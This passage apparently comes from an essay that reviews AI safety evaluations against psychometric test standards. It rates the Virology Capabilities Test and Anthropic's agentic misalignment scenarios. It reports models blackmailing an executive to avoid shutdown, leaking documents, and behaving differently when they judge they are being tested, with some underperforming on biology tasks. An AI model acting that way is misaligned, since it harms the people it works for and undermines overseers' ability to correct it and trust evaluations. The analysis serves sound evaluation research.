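| Silent updates | Is it still the same system? | A small set of tasks that someone reruns regularly, and the change that would trigger a full retest |

Only the developer can say whether a model was trained on the test, and even the developer may not know everything in the training data. "We searched the training data for these 100 tasks and found 12" is more useful than "we did not train on the test", because a reviewer can ask how the search worked and look at the 12 tasks separately.

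If the developer supplies nothing, the reviewer should give a 0 for missing information, as on EFPA's form, and not assume that the model cheated. For an alignment evaluation, the question about changed behaviour should count as critical. Without an answer, good results support only a claim about how the model behaves in tests. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

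## Two worked reviews: a virology test and a test of harmful behaviour by agents

The author wrote the two reviews below as illustrations, using public documents. They lack much of what a real review needs. Nobody ran the tests for them, no second rater assessed the tests independently, and the test makers had no chance to reply.

Both reviews use the same form, which opens with an unrated, neutral description followed by six parts rated on EFPA's scale from 0 (too little information) to 4 (excellent). Like Nitko's outline for evaluating a test, the form ends with a recommendation for each purpose, so some parts get two ratings, one for each purpose. Critical ratings are in bold in the tables, as EFPA suggests, and a bold 0 or 1 means the test falls below the minimum standard for that purpose.

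### Review 1: the Virology Capabilities Test

The first use under review is to track how much models know about troubleshooting virology experiments. The second is to show that a model gives real help to an attacker.

*Description.* Götting and colleagues introduced the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed it with 57 virologists, according to *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a commentary that presents the results from the makers' side. The original version has 322 questions, many with images. Each question lists four to ten statements, and test takers get credit only if they select every correct statement and no others.

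The newsletter *AISN 52 An Expert Virology Benchmark* reports that virologists with doctorates wrote and validated the questions. Many came from problems in their own experiments, and the makers tried to avoid questions that a web search could answer. The test covers laboratory methods that could be used in medicine or misused. According to SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5, it leaves out general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material.

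The table combines the original results with four later sources: a study of novices, SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5, Anthropic's model report on Claude Mythos 5.1, and Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares 13 open models.

| Test taker | Questions | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices with internet access | 60 of the questions | 5.1% | *LLM Novice Uplift* |
| Virologists with internet access | Those in their own field | 22.1% | *AISN 52* |
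| Novices with internet access and AI models | 60 of the questions | 27.7% | *LLM Novice Uplift* |
| OpenAI's o3 | Original version | 43.8% | *AISN 52* |
| GPT-5.5, before release | Original version | 52.0% | SecureBio |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's updated set-up | 55% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's updated set-up | 58% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic's updated set-up | 59% | Anthropic |
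| GLM-5.2, the best of the 13 open models | 107 questions without images, July 2026 version | 56.4% | Reflection AI |

The test gets a 2 for *purpose*. Its makers state clearly what it measures and what it leaves out, but they are vaguer about the decision it should inform. AI Frontiers calls the score a "reasonable proxy of genuinely useful virological ability" and adds that malicious users could benefit from this ability as much as researchers. It doesn't describe a particular attacker or say which step of an attack the questions represent.

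*Documentation: 2.* The question format and scoring rule are clear enough for an outsider to score an answer by hand, but the versions are harder to follow. By July 2026, the test had shrunk from 322 questions to 279. Reflection AI's report gives the new number but no reason for the change, so readers can't tell whether the makers removed faulty, leaked or easy questions. Removing each kind would affect the comparison with older scores differently.

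The software that runs the test also affects scores. When Anthropic updated its set-up to support newer models' reasoning settings, Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55% and Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful for its risk assessment. That is reasonable, since both models are far above its threshold, but someone comparing the models' virology knowledge would reach opposite conclusions with the two set-ups.

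*Precision: 3.* SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's score as 52.0% ± 0.3%, from at least ten runs. Such a small margin can only describe how much the score varies between runs on the same questions. For a conclusion about virology troubleshooting in general, the 322 questions are a sample. If they are independent, the standard error is about

√(0.52 × 0.48 / 322) = 0.028

or 2.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from 47% to 57%. The questions may not be fully independent, because 57 virologists contributed to them, or nearly six questions per person. If results on one person's questions correlated at 0.1, the standard error would rise to about 3.4 points.

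Scores on the 107 questions without images have a standard error of 4.8 points. Reflection AI's own model, Beam, scored 52% on them and came joint third, 4.4 points behind GLM-5.2. That gap is smaller than the standard error, so the ranking alone is weak evidence of which model is better. A question-by-question comparison of the two might be more precise. The test can still easily distinguish current models from o3 or from the experts' average, which is enough for a rating of 3.

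Lucky guesses hardly affect the scores. Someone who tossed a coin for each statement would answer a four-statement question correctly one time in 16, and a ten-statement question one time in 1,024.

*Validity for tracking knowledge: 2.* The best evidence is that virologists do far better than novices. In *LLM Novice Uplift*, experts averaged 22.2% and novices without AI 5.1%, although the novices had up to 90 minutes per question and the experts only 15 to 30. The comparison is rough because the novices were ten people with backgrounds such as English, psychology and film, but a test unrelated to virology would hardly produce such a gap.

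The experts' low average is also the main reason for doubt. Virologists answering questions in their own field, with internet access, agreed fully with the answer key less than a quarter of the time. The strict scoring explains part of this. If a question has seven statements and a virologist judges each one correctly 80% of the time, the chance of getting all seven right is 0.8⁷, or 21%, close to the experts' average. With 92.5% accuracy per statement, the chance would be 58%, which is Mythos 5.1's score. The model's score is more than two and a half times the experts', but its advantage on each statement may be much smaller.

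The answer key may also contain errors. If the key were wrong or debatable on one statement in 20, about 30% of questions with seven statements would contain at least one such statement. A perfect virologist might then score only 70%, and the best models would be closer to the highest achievable score than they appear. A reviewer would also ask whether VCT scores reflect virology knowledge specifically or general scientific ability.

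Formatting can also affect scores. The instructions use a dollar sign to mark where the answer goes, and some models copied the sign into their answers. Reflection AI removed the sign before scoring, because the software would otherwise have treated clear answers as missing.

*Validity for help to an attacker: 1.* AI access raised the novices' score from 5.1% to 27.7%, above the experts' average. Models therefore help people without a biology background answer VCT questions, but this result doesn't show that the answers help them do anything else, because the only outcome measured was the test score. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues measured practical work, and novices with AI were no more likely than those without it to complete the core tasks.

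The novices also got less out of the models than the models' own scores would suggest. They could use o3, which alone scored 43.8% on the full test, but they averaged 27.7% on their 60 questions. The two sets of questions differ, so the size of this loss is uncertain. *LLM Novice Uplift* also found that the best model alone outperformed people using models on most of its benchmarks.

SecureBio's biologists have also assessed models by working with them. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reports that the model gave experts meaningful help on tasks with potential for misuse, although human input remained necessary. This evidence is closer to the second use than a test score is. But the biologists were judging one model in open-ended work, so their judgement can't show how much help a model with a given VCT score would provide.

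The rating for norms and thresholds is "not applicable" for tracking knowledge and 1 for help to an attacker. Tracking models requires no human norm group, but a claim about help to an attacker depends on comparing the model with people. If the experts who took the test all came from the 57 contributors, they numbered at most 57, far below EFPA's guide figure of 300 for high-stakes decisions. The experts also answered different questions, because each received questions in their own field that they had not written or reviewed.

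The guide figure of 300 people for a norm group may be unrealistic here. AI Frontiers puts the number of virologists from top programmes at a few hundred, so a group that size might require nearly all of them. EFPA allows reviewers to adapt its figures, and a well-described random sample of 100 would deserve a rating of at least 2, but the contributors were not a random sample.

SecureBio reports that GPT-5.5 outperformed every expert who took the test. Even if 57 experts had been drawn at random, this result would be consistent with up to 5% of virologists doing better than the model. An individual score can also be based on very few questions. On another SecureBio test, the only expert who matched or beat GPT-5.5 had answered only two questions.

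Anthropic treats a VCT score as notable if it reaches the experts' average of 22.1%. o3 scored almost twice that in April 2025, so passing this threshold no longer distinguishes one leading model from another. AI Frontiers gives a good argument for a low threshold: ordinary virologists already have enough skill to cause serious harm, so a developer that waited until its model beat the best of them would be too late. The threshold is therefore a sensible early warning, but it doesn't show how much practical help a model with a score of 22%, or 58%, would give.

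*Reactivity: 2.* This part covers whether a model might refuse, deliberately underperform or already know the questions. GPT-5.5 refused none of the VCT questions when OpenAI had switched off its biological content filters. Anthropic ran several tests on an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards, and it still occasionally refused or underperformed on biology tasks. Some scores may therefore be slightly too low.

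Leaked questions are the more important risk when scores are high. The makers have not published the answers, but several developers have run the test, and each copy could leak. Results on SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which follows the same design with different questions, are some reassurance. GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% on it, again outperforming every expert. Memorising the VCT alone would not produce that result, though both tests could have leaked. Results on new questions that no developer has received would be better evidence.

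| Part | Tracks troubleshooting knowledge | Shows real help to an attacker | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 2 | 2 | Clear subject, vague decision |
| Documentation | 2 | 2 | Clear scoring, unexplained change of version |
| Precision | **3** | **3** | Standard error of about 3 points on the full test |
| Validity evidence | **2** | **1** | Experts beat novices, but no link to practical success |
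| Norms and thresholds | Not applicable | **1** | Few experts, and a threshold that models passed long ago |
| Reactivity | **2** | **2** | Private questions, but no results on unseen ones |

The test is acceptable, with limits, for tracking large changes in what models know about virology troubleshooting. Users should compare only scores from the same version and set-up, and should not rank models less than about five points apart without a question-by-question analysis.

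*The test falls below the minimum standard for judging whether a model would help an attacker.* A high score is a good reason to investigate a model further or add safeguards as a precaution, but it can't show by itself that the model would make an attack more likely to succeed. This verdict doesn't mean the model is safe, because failing to demonstrate a danger doesn't rule it out.

### Review 2: Anthropic's agentic misalignment scenarios

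Here, the first use is to show that an AI agent can behave harmfully. The second is to estimate how often agents do so in deployment, when people use them for real work.

*Description.* *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. Each model worked as an agent at a fictional company and could read and send emails. In the best-known scenario, the model learns that an executive plans to shut it down that afternoon and is having an affair, which it can use to blackmail the executive. In another scenario, it can leak confidential documents to a competitor. In a third, which the researchers describe as extremely contrived, it can cancel an emergency alert and leave an executive to die.

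The researchers varied two things: whether the agent's assigned goal conflicted with the company's plans, and whether the agent faced replacement. They ran each model 100 times per condition. These are some of the blackmail results, with 95% intervals that use the Wilson method, which works well for rates near 0% or 100%:

| Model | Blackmail rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 90–98% |
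| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 90–98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 71–87% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 71–87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 70–86% |
| o3, in an adapted scenario | 9% | 5–16% |
| o4-mini, in an adapted scenario | 1% | 0–5% |

The researchers adapted the scenario for o3 and o4-mini because these models often misunderstood the original.

*Purpose: 4.* Lynch and colleagues wanted to find out whether models would choose to do harm when they had no harmless way to reach their goal or avoid replacement. They state that they had seen no such behaviour in real deployments, and that real situations usually offer more options. They also warn that the test's emails place the important facts close together, which may have made blackmail seem like the obvious next step in a story. With these caveats, the makers themselves caution against the second use, and the rating is high because they do so clearly.

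*Documentation: 3.* The researchers published their code, so others can read the prompts, rerun the scenarios and change them. A full record of the scenario drafts would earn a 4. If a team tries 20 versions of a scenario and keeps the one in which models misbehave most, the final rate of misbehaviour partly reflects how hard the team searched. This wouldn't matter to someone who wants to know whether blackmail is possible, but it would seriously mislead someone who took the rate as typical.

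*The test scores 4 on precision for showing that the behaviour can occur and 1 for estimating how often it does.* Chance can't plausibly explain 96 cases of blackmail in 100 runs, and the result would barely change if the grader had wrongly counted a few harmless emails. o4-mini's 1% is less reliable because a single grading error could account for all of it.

For the second use, the number of scenarios matters more than the number of runs. Running the blackmail scenario 10,000 times would narrow the interval around 96% to less than a percentage point, but a user would still not know how the same agent behaves when handling invoices or repairing software.

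*Validity for showing that the behaviour can occur: 3.* The transcripts contain the threatening emails, so reviewers can see the behaviour directly instead of inferring it from a questionnaire. In many of them, the model reasons that blackmail would be wrong but decides it is the best way to reach its goal. This reasoning may not be what led to the action, but it makes a simple misunderstanding less likely.

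The controls are also useful. When the agent faced neither a goal conflict nor replacement, blackmail disappeared, even though the emails still revealed the affair. Direct instructions against such behaviour reduced it but did not eliminate it.

The most common objection is that the scenarios are artificial. A model trained on thousands of thrillers may recognise the plot and continue it, even if it has no tendency to blackmail people outside stories. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) makes a wider criticism of research on AI scheming. It compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, in which researchers attributed human traits to animals too readily, relied on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory.

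The charge of relying on anecdotes is weak here, because Lynch and colleagues report rates over many runs and compare conditions. The objection that the scenario reads like a thriller is stronger, but an agent with access to a real inbox could also mistake reality for a story, and its threatening email would do the same damage. The evidence therefore supports the first use, though only for situations where the agent has a strong reason to do harm and few alternatives.

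*Validity for estimating how often: 0.* The rate of a behaviour in deployment depends on how often each kind of situation arises and how often the agent misbehaves in it:

rate in deployment = sum over situations of (share of tasks × rate of misbehaviour)

Suppose one task in ten million gives an agent both a threat of replacement and a secret to exploit. At a blackmail rate of 96%, this situation would add about one case of blackmail per ten million tasks. If such situations were a thousand times more common, they would add about one per 10,000. The study reports rates of misbehaviour for a few situations but not what share of tasks each situation makes up, so nobody can calculate the overall rate.

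*Norms and thresholds: not applicable for showing that the behaviour can occur, 0 for estimating how often it does.* One clear case is enough to show that the behaviour can occur. To use an estimate of how often it does, a company would need to know what rate is tolerable, which would depend on what its agents can access. The 16 models are a useful comparison group, but an agent that is less prone to blackmail than the other 15 may still not be safe enough to manage a company's email.

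The test scores 3 on reactivity for showing that the behaviour can occur, and 1 for estimating how often it occurs. Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test or in real use. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was in a test.

This counts against the idea that the model blackmails only because it recognises a fictional story. But the researchers could not assign the model's beliefs at random. The runs in which it concluded that the situation was real may have differed in other ways, and what it wrote may not match what it "believed", if that word applies at all. Lynch and colleagues are also cautious about this.

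For the first use, the result is mostly reassuring, since recognising the test seems to make misbehaviour less common. For the second, it is a serious problem, because the overall rate depends on how often the model classifies the situation as real. If it did so in a quarter of runs, the rate would be 0.25 × 55.1 + 0.75 × 6.5, or 19%. If it did so in three quarters, the rate would be 43%. A small change in wording that made the emails more believable could therefore double the rate.

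The scenarios are also public, and developers can train on similar ones. Given the results in *Teaching Claude Why*, a blackmail rate of 0% for a new model is weak evidence unless the developer discloses how it trained the model.

| Part | Shows that the behaviour can occur | Estimates how often it occurs in deployment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 4 | 4 | Clear aim, with explicit warnings about the limits |
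| Documentation | 3 | 3 | Public code, but no full record of drafts |
| Precision | **4** | **1** | Many runs of very few scenarios |
| Validity evidence | **3** | **0** | Harmful actions on record, but no data on how common the situations are |
| Norms and thresholds | Not applicable | **0** | No basis for a tolerable rate |
| Reactivity | **3** | **1** | Behaviour differs greatly with the model's stated view of the situation |

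*The test is recommended for showing that the behaviour can occur.* The study is good evidence that several leading models from mid-2025 could choose blackmail under pressure. A company could reasonably cite it as a reason to limit what an agent can read and send without human approval. For newer models, the test is informative only if the model chooses blackmail.

The test falls below the minimum standard for estimating how often agents behave harmfully. Its results don't justify quoting 96% as the chance that an agent will blackmail someone, or using the difference between 96% and 80% to choose the safer of two products.

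### Where two competent reviewers could differ

The rating of the VCT's validity for tracking knowledge is the most debatable one in the first review. A virologist might give it a 1, because experts in the right field agree with the answer key on only 22% of questions, and nobody should call the key correct until other experts have checked it. A measurement specialist might give it a 3, because experts score four times as high as novices and newer models do better than older ones. A 1 would put the test below the minimum standard for its most natural use.

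An editor would do better to ask each reviewer which fact would change their mind than to average the two ratings, because readers would learn nothing from the average. The virologist would have to explain how an arbitrary key could produce such a large gap between experts and novices, even though the novices had more time. The specialist would have to explain how a test can be good if a perfect virologist might not score above 70%. Neither has a convincing answer, so a 1 is too harsh and a 3 is too generous. The published rating is still 2, the same as the average, but the editor can now explain it in the review and specify what evidence is missing.

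The editor could also obtain that evidence. Two virologists with no ties to the test's makers could each read 40 randomly chosen questions with the official answers and mark every statement they dispute. At 20 minutes per question, this would take about 27 hours in total. If they disputed nothing, probably fewer than 7% of the test's questions would have faults they could recognise, and the rating could rise to 3. If they both rejected the answers to 12 of the 40, the virologist's rating of 1 would look much more reasonable.

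The rating most open to dispute in the second review is validity for showing that the behaviour can occur. A security engineer might give it a 4, because the agent sent the email and its motives make no difference to the victim. A psychologist might give it a 2, because the agent acted in a story the researchers had built around a single tempting option.

These two reviewers are probably rating different claims. The engineer is rating the claim that a model can blackmail someone in a simulated company, for which the evidence is excellent, while the psychologist is rating the claim that a model would do so in a real company, for which the evidence is indirect. The editor should ask both to rate the claim that users rely on. A company that limits its agents' access because of the study is relying on the psychologist's claim, but it only needs the risk to be large enough to justify a precaution.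 A 3 fits that use, provided that the verdict includes the conditions of the study.

Some disagreements do not need a third rater. For the second use of the agent scenarios, one reviewer might rate reactivity 0 because the researchers did not assign the model's beliefs at random, while another might rate it 2 because the researchers measured and published the difference. The verdict would be the same either way, because two other critical ratings for that use are 0. The editor can choose a rating, record both opinions and save the third rater for disagreements that could change the verdict.

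### What the makers could supply

Some improvements require only documents that the makers may already have, but others need new research, which the makers of a free test can hardly pay for alone.

| Test | What would help | Who could supply it | Rating that could rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | A list of changes between the versions with 322 and 279 questions, and several models' scores on both | SecureBio | Documentation, from 2 to 3 or 4 |
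| VCT | The number of experts, how they were chosen, and how many questions each answered | SecureBio | Norms, from 1 to 2 if the group turns out to be representative |
| VCT | Scores on new questions that no developer has received | SecureBio, with model access from developers | Reactivity, from 2 to 3 |
| VCT | A laboratory trial in which separate groups use models with different scores | Developers or governments, with an independent laboratory | Validity for help to an attacker, from 1 to 2 or more |
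| Agent scenarios | A record of all draft scenarios and the results for each | Lynch and colleagues | Documentation, from 3 to 4 |
| Agent scenarios | Runs with and without signs of a test, assigned at random | Lynch and colleagues, or anyone who uses their code | Reactivity for showing that the behaviour can occur, from 3 to 4 |
| Agent scenarios | Counts of how often agents at work meet threats, goal conflicts and exploitable secrets | Developers and companies that use agents | Validity for estimating how often, from 0 to 1 or 2 |

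The last item is the hardest to get, because someone must examine large numbers of real tasks, many of them confidential. OpenAI has done something related for its own staff's work. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a simulated deployment with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra produced roughly half as many serious warnings of misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol. Tasks drawn from ordinary work are a much better basis for estimating rates than a few invented emergencies. If a behaviour never appeared in 54,000 independent tasks, its true rate on such tasks would probably be below one in 18,000.

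That limit would apply only to similar tasks, and coding at OpenAI rarely involves an executive's private emails. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. A developer could combine the two methods, using records of ordinary work to count how often risky situations arise and invented scenarios to measure what agents do in such situations. Both numbers would still be uncertain, but they would give a reviewer evidence to rate.
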